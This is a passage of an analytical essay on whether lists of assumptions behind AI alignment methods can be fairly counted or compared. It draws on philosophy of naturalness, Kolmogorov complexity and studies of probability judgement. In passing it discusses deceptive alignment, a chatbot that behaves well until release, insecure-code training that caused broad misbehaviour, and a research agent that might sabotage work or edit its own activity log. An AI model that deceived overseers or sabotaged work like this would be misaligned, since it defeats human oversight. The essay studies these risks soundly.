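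The philosopher David Lewis gives the strongest answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He holds that the members of any collection, however miscellaneous, share a property that nothing else has. Only a small minority of properties are natural, and being grue is not among them. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties help to explain what things can cause.

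Lewis needed this distinction partly to solve a problem that also affects assumption counts. For any theory, we can invent a predicate F that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. "Everything is F" then states the whole theory as one short axiom. The chatbot company could do the same by calling a method "sound" when all its assumptions hold and listing "the method is sound" as its only assumption. Lewis's remedy is to compare theories only after writing their axioms in terms that refer to perfectly natural properties. He admits that it is still hard to say what makes one formulation simpler than another, but he thinks the problem would be insoluble if all vocabularies were equally good.

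Lewis thinks we discover natural properties together with laws, rather than choosing the properties by taste. He says that physicists posit properties such as the "colours" of quarks, the particles inside protons, because physicists need such properties to state satisfactory laws.

Philosophers disagree about whether to accept Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne illustrate it by comparing negative charge with the contrived property of being negatively charged or belonging to a spoon. Lewis would call the first far more natural. Hardly anyone would dispute that example, but Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers think talking about naturalness at all has been a serious mistake for the subject.

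Naturalness is hard to apply to assumption counts because the perfectly natural properties, if there are any, probably belong to fundamental physics, and "accurate in pharmacies" is far from being one of them. Lewis allows degrees of naturalness, but it isn't clear whether accuracy or matching is the more natural term for describing a chatbot.

Some of the terms that matter may also look contrived, so we can't dismiss a term just for looking that way. A chatbot that answers accurately until release and inaccurately afterwards has a property much like grue, and every test before release would fit both "accurate" and "accurate until release". Dung and Mai include a similar case among their failure modes, a system that learns to behave well in training and changes its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

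Another reply to Miller is that statements in his two vocabularies don't mean the same thing. On this view, "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" are different claims, because the first is one step away from "cold, rainy and windy" and the second is three steps away from that description's supposed translation, "cold, non-Minnesotan and non-Arizonan". This removes the contradiction, but forecasters who use different words could then no longer compare their results. Two inspectors of the same chatbot who used different words would have the same problem, which is roughly what the sceptic about counting claimed.

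### Terms that already work

A more modest defence relies on a vocabulary's record of successful predictions instead of on natural properties. Pharmacists agree on what a dose is, and cryptographers agree on what it means to factor a number. They keep these terms because they have long used them to make predictions that came true. Goodman's answer to his puzzle also relied on past use. Every observation that bore out "green" also fitted "grue", so he could not choose between the words by their success. But people had used "green" in far more predictions.

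This is a good reason to count wrong doses rather than wrong doses on rainy days. But a successful science can have more than one good vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as the basic terms. They have little need to choose, because they aren't ranking theories by the number of items on a list.

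### Description length and its constant

Computer scientists have a theorem that seems to make the choice of vocabulary unimportant. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Programs differ in length from one language to another, but an interpreter written in language A can run any program written in language B. Putting that interpreter in front of a B program gives an A program that produces the same text. So for every text x,

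K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest A program that produces x, K_B(x) is the length of the shortest B program, and c is the length of the interpreter. This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two languages but not on the text.

For long texts the constant hardly matters. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Andrey Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits. That is negligible for *War and Peace*, which takes up millions of bits even after compression. The paper's own rough estimate of the constant is 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the size of interpreters for early home computers.

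Assumptions are much shorter than novels. "The pharmacists would approve an answer only if it is true." has 59 characters, or 472 bits at 8 bits each. Even Kolmogorov's estimate of a few hundred bits is about the length of that sentence, and the higher estimates are 21 to 212 times as long.

The constant is large enough to reverse rankings. Suppose one assumption takes 300 bits in language A and another takes 400. If the constant is 200 bits, they could take 500 and 350 in language B. If the constant is the same in both directions, a ranking is certain to hold in both languages only when the gap is more than twice the constant. With a constant of 10,000 bits, two lists of assumptions would have to differ by more than 20,000 bits, or about 2,500 characters. Full safety cases might differ by that much, but lists of five assumptions rarely will.

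The theorem also leaves Lewis's problem unsolved, because one can design a language that gives any chosen assumption a very short description. Leonid Levin, who worked on making the constant small, thought it might be possible to reduce it to tens of bits. He wrote that reducing it to a few bits would require "a very explicit idea of the concept of 'naturalness'", so the choice of terms would matter again.

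Even if everyone agreed on a language, an assumption with a short description would not necessarily be safe. For example, "The pharmacists are never wrong" is short and almost certainly false.

### Unsettled terms in alignment

The defence from working science is the most useful one for the parts of a safety argument that belong to an established field. We can state an assumption about password hashing or wrong doses in terms that specialists have tested for years. But much of an alignment argument concerns an AI system's goals, honesty and generalisation, and researchers have not agreed on what these words mean.

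Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "alignment" either. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes three uses of the word. It can mean that a system reliably does its task, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, or that it does not optimise for undesirable effects in the real world, such as taking control from humans. For example, reducing a system's false statements helps it do its task, but researchers worried about takeover may object that this also makes the system more competent, and so more dangerous unless developers add specific countermeasures. An analyst would therefore list different assumptions for the same method depending on which meaning of "alignment" they used.

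"Deception" has a similar problem. Suppose a method assumes that a chatbot does not deceive its users, and the chatbot misleads a nurse about a dose. If deception means only misleading someone, the assumption has failed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which warns researchers against describing AI systems too readily in mental terms, counts misleading someone as deception only if the system also privately maintains an accurate representation of the facts. By that definition, the assumption may still hold, because the chatbot might have been wrong about the dose.

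The wording of categories can change a published ranking. Dung and Mai mainly use their grid to find techniques that fail together, but they also call two techniques promising because these have "the lowest number of failure modes". The two are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and trains the systems on the combined results. In their table, iterated amplification has two failure modes, as does representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty.

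Two of the categories in that table are deceptive alignment, where a system pretends to share its developers' aims, and dangerous generalisation from training. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, explains deceptive alignment as a goal that generalised wrongly, combined with enough intelligence and situational awareness. Someone who accepts this could reasonably merge the two categories into one. Representation engineering would then have one failure mode and iterated amplification would still have two, so the tie would be broken without any new evidence about either technique. (Dung and Mai's text is harder on iterated amplification than their table is, because it says that deception and collusion may be problems there too.)

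### Testing a vocabulary by its predictions

Lewis's remark about physics suggests that we could prefer the vocabulary that best predicts which assumptions will fail together, and we can test which vocabulary that is.

Researchers might use one method to build 1,000 chatbots and find that 100 are inaccurate in hospitals. They might also find that 10 of those 100 are inaccurate in pharmacies, as are 90 of the other 900. Both rates are 10%, so knowing whether a chatbot is inaccurate in hospitals doesn't help predict whether it is inaccurate in pharmacies, and it makes sense to count the two failures separately. But the failures are related if we describe the second one as a mismatch between pharmacies and hospitals. That mismatch occurs in 90 of the 100 chatbots that are inaccurate in hospitals, but in only 90 of the other 900.

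In another possible result, 98 of the 100 chatbots that are inaccurate in hospitals are also inaccurate in pharmacies, compared with 18 of the other 900, so accuracy in the two settings usually fails together. Matching fails for 2% of the chatbots whether or not they are accurate in hospitals, so the matching terms separate the failures properly. If chatbot Y came from this group, its inaccuracy in both settings would probably have one cause.

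This test does not always favor one vocabulary over the other. If each setting were independently as likely to fail as to succeed, the failures would be independent in both vocabularies.

Something like the second result has already been seen in real systems. Dung and Mai describe work by Betley and colleagues in which training language models to write insecure code made them behave badly in many unrelated areas. Later research traced this to internal representations associated with "evil" personas that the models had learned earlier. A list organised by task would count "the model writes secure code" and "the model does not give harmful advice" as separate assumptions, but if our vocabulary included personas, we would expect them to fail together.

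This is a promising way to choose terms, but researchers have only been able to study failures they can observe in existing systems. To compare vocabularies fairly, they would have to record failures in words that both sides accept, such as wrong doses or insecure code, and then check the predictions on new models. That will be hardest for deception, because no one will record a failure when a system successfully deceives its developers.

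## Whether dividing a list differently changes people's judgements

How a list is worded and divided would do little harm if readers corrected for it. A reviewer who noticed that Company A's one vague line covers at least as much as Company B's twenty conditions would not be misled by the count. Since the 1970s, psychologists and decision researchers have studied how people read such lists. Hardly any of their participants were judging AI systems, but they too had to estimate how likely something was, or how much it mattered, from a list that somebody else had divided.

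### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with the failure at the top and a branch for each group of causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew trees with four to eight branches for a car that fails to start. One tree had seven: a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many came from each branch.

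Other participants saw a tree with three of the branches missing. Cars still fail for the missing reasons, so these cases should have moved to "all other problems". If people with the full tree put 40 cases under the three branches and 5 under "all other problems", people with the shortened tree should put 45 under "all other problems". The actual increase fell well short of what it should have been. College students and experienced garage mechanics were both largely insensitive to what the tree left out.

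In a safety argument, "all other problems" corresponds to the chance that the argument fails for a reason nobody listed. DeepMind's abstract leaves out centralized development, so someone who reads only the abstract has to allow for that kind of omission. Mechanics see cars fail every week, and nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI, so it would be surprising if reviewers of alignment methods did much better than the mechanics.

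In the same experiments, adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects on people's estimates. But when Fischhoff and his co-authors presented one branch as two separate branches, people judged that problem to be more important. If readers treat assumptions the same way, twenty conditions indented under one heading may make much the same impression as the heading alone, while twenty separate headings may make the assumption seem more important.

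### Spelling out the parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description H has some support, s(H), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If A is the alternative, then

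judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose "the chatbot will fail somehow" has a support of 2 and "it will not fail" has a support of 8. The judged probability of failure is then 2/10, or 20%. A description that lists particular failures may remind people of ones they had overlooked, or make known ones more vivid. If this raises the support for failure from 2 to 3, the judged probability for the same chatbot rises to 3/11, or about 27%.

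An assumption is false if it fails in any one of the ways it could fail. We would therefore expect readers to find "the trained model generalises as intended" safer when those ways are not listed than when they are. Company A would then benefit from being vague even with readers who don't count assumptions.

Doctors show the effect in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list, which added appendicitis and two other diagnoses before "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a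 total of 69%, although both figures cover the same possibilities. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
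| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the total should be 100%. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, but they still made the error. When Redelmeier and his co-authors gave 149 medical students only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or not, the two groups' averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This suggests that people underrate possibilities that nobody spelled out, rather than simply overrating whatever they are asked about.

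Wording also changed what students said they would do. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. A brain scan was recommended by 20% of those whose text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and by 32% of those whose text also mentioned four other diagnoses. Both texts said that many diagnoses were possible.

This is a difficulty for weighting by content as well as for counting. The total weight of a list is the same however we divide it, but only if the probabilities are consistent. A reviewer who gives a merged assumption a 10% chance of being false gives it a weight of 0.152 bits. If the same reviewer then sees three mutually exclusive ways for it to fail and gives each a 6% chance, the total chance of failure is 18% and the weight is 0.286 bits. Nobody will notice the contradiction unless someone asks for both estimates.

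### Details that lower an estimate

Spelling out a possibility does not always make it seem more likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave short stories to 162 first-year students in England and the United States. One was about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others made the same estimate for "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

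All three questions describe the same event. Across the stories, the average estimate was 56.2% for the plain version, 57.3% when the question mentioned a typical example, such as tarantulas, and 44.6% when it mentioned an untypical one, such as horses. Two other groups memorized the examples before answering the plain question, and their averages stayed at about 55%. An untypical example therefore lowered the estimate only when it was part of the question.

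Hadjichristidis and his co-authors suggest that people think of a category through its typical members, so an unusual example draws their attention to a case that seems unlikely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, where typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered the judged probability.

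In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially if people could already call the details to mind easily. They think the longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions in which people's estimates for the parts add up to less than 100%, the reverse of what happened in Tel Aviv.

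The choice of examples also affects people's estimates. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked some participants how likely it was that an Italian businessman would travel "to Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". For others, the examples were Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Over four experiments with 1,115 people, varied examples produced higher estimates overall than similar ones.

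The effect that Tversky and Koehler described is therefore less dependable than the medical results suggest. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski say it is "not a robust phenomenon", and note that its proponents predicted it three times in one set of experiments and observed it twice. This means we cannot correct for it when comparing safety arguments by subtracting a set amount for each extra line. A company that wanted an assumption to look safe might illustrate its failure with an odd example, such as a user who asks about doses in Latin.

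### Splitting what a buyer cares about

A buyer choosing a chatbot has to decide how much each feature matters and how likely each failure is. To help, decision analysts draw a value tree, which divides what a person wants into objectives and then into measurable attributes. The person gives each attribute a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. These weights measure importance, so they differ from the weights in bits.

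Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight trees with three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree with more detail. This happened with several ways of eliciting weights, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the analysts worked out the weights from people's overall judgements of the options.

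These are group results, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages over large groups do not show how individuals behave. An average weight can rise even if many people kept the same weights or lowered them. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight, and could change the order of the attributes. The proposed reason is that people's answers mostly reflect which attribute matters more, and only partly how much more.

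For example, a buyer might think accuracy deserves 40% of the weight, price 32% and ease of use 28%, but report only their order by giving them 3, 2 and 1 points. Accuracy then gets 3 of 6 points, or 50%. If we divide accuracy into two equally important parts, doses and side effects, each deserves 20%, so both rank below price and ease of use. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the two parts together get 3 of 10, or 30%. If we divide ease of use into two equal parts instead, its weight rises from 17% to 30%.

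### Attempts to remove the effect

One way to correct for the bias is to estimate it and subtract it. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* gives a model for doing this. The model is based on the conjecture that people first divide the weight equally among the attributes in each part of the tree, then adjust towards their real preferences, but not far enough.

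Suppose our buyer adjusts only halfway from equal weights to the right ones. With three attributes, accuracy starts at 33.3% and ends at 36.7%, below the 40% it deserves. With four, accuracy is split into doses and side effects, which each start at 25% and end at 22.5%, so accuracy gets 45% in total. An analyst who knows that the buyer adjusts halfway can double each adjustment and recover 20% for each part. The same correction would give the wrong weights for a buyer who only ranks the attributes, so the analyst has to know which kind of buyer is answering.

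If this conjecture is right, it also helps to weight the broad objectives before anyone sees their parts. Accuracy would then be one of three objectives, however finely the analyst later divides it. This fits Fischhoff's finding that detail inside a branch had little effect. Weighting the broad objectives first does not remove the pull towards equal weights, and somebody still has to choose those objectives, just as somebody has to write a fixed template.

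Redelmeier and his co-authors say no simple method eliminates the effect on probabilities. They suggest that doctors should know about it, divide broad categories into parts, and compare possibilities described at similar levels of detail. They think spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis could also reduce overconfidence. For the two chatbot companies, this would mean asking A to write out its conditions before comparing them with B's. Merging B's conditions into one line would also put the two on the same level, but it would hide the kind of possibilities that doctors tended to underrate.

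### What people who build AI write down

These experiments show how people respond to lists that someone else has written. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (*Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, 2025) studied how people who build machine-learning systems themselves come up with assumptions. They advertised in AI communities on Slack and LinkedIn, received 52 responses and interviewed 22 people chosen for their experience. Most were engineers, data scientists or managers, 16 were men, and 18 worked in the Global North. The interviews lasted about an hour.

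In the first part, participants described how they identify and deal with assumptions. In the second, they analysed passages from the documentation of the large language models PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, discussed their disagreements and grouped the codes into themes.

Researchers found that practitioners can write different assumptions to support the same conclusion. What people wrote depended on their training, their organization and their idea of what an assumption is. Some treated assumptions as background facts outside the work, for example that numbers can model human behaviour. Others used the word for particular decisions about data or the model.

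One question in the PaLM 2 report is whether the developers prioritized the perspectives of particular groups when they chose annotators, the people who label data. The answer is "No". If the goal is to hire annotators inclusively, Mothilal and colleagues find three assumptions in that one word: one about what an inclusive group is, one that changing any group's share would be worse than doing nothing, and one that hiring stays inclusive if nobody gets priority.

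Participants also disagreed on how detailed a record should be. The researchers call the maximum level of detail "ambiguous and context-dependent", and participants' organizations gave them no structured instructions. One technical lead reported rewriting each assumption until it was short and clear, and later forgetting the thinking behind it. Merging assumptions can lose this reasoning even though the merged statement is logically equivalent to the original list.

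Participants did not always read carefully either. A data scientist compared the safety reports that accompany language models to "terms and conditions". Others said that technical colleagues often stop questioning a comparison once they see a figure such as "40% higher". If reviewers of alignment methods do the same, they might ask fewer questions about a table of weights in bits than about a vague list.

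The interviews are good evidence that people differ, but they do not show by how much. The researchers were studying the sources of confusion and did not set out to measure how closely the participants' lists matched. The participants also worked on machine learning in general, and few would have had reason to assess a method like debate.

### A study that would test this directly

A better test would give several independent teams the same alignment methods. The organizers could choose four methods meant to achieve the same result in the same setting, such as preventing a research agent in an offline data centre from sabotaging its work. They would describe each method at similar length and leave out its authors' own list of assumptions.

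Twelve teams of three, with nobody who had worked on any of the methods, would then do the following:

1. List the essential assumptions of each method.
2. Rewrite each list as testable claims, each with an observation that would refute it or "none known".
3. Estimate the probability that every assumption on the list is true, from which the organizers calculate its weight in bits.

Each team would in effect rank the four methods three times, by the length of its first list, by the length of its testable list and by weight. For any two teams, the organizers would check how many of the six pairs of methods both teams put in the same order. Teams that ranked at random would agree on three pairs on average. If real teams agreed on five pairs by weight but only three by count, the counts would reflect differences between the teams more than differences between the methods.

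Agreement on the items is harder to measure, because one team may write as a single item what another writes as four. The organizers could ask judges whether each item follows from the other team's whole list, without telling them which team wrote what. If six of the first team's eight items follow from the second team's list, and six of the second team's twelve follow from the first's, then the first team found little that the second missed, while half of the second team's items are new. Splitting items would change these proportions too, so the organizers should publish the items that only one team found.

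Teams might also agree because they all overlooked the same thing. To check for this, the organizers could plant a weakness in one description, such as an activity log that the agent can edit, and see how many teams notice it. They could also repeat the fault-tree test by asking each team how likely each method is to fail for a reason not on the team's list, then comparing the answers with the reasons the other teams found.

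A separate experiment would test whether dividing the assumptions differently changes which method reviewers prefer. About 200 reviewers would compare methods X and Y. Half would see X's assumptions merged into one line and Y's split into ten, and the other half would see the reverse. The merged and split versions would be logically equivalent. If the division makes no difference, about the same share of each half should prefer X. With 100 reviewers in each half, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% preferring X in one half and 60% in the other.

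The whole study would take a lot of work. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case on scheming took three months part-time, and here each team would have four methods to examine. It would make sense to run the experiment with 200 reviewers first, since it needs only two versions of two lists and perhaps an hour of each reviewer's time.
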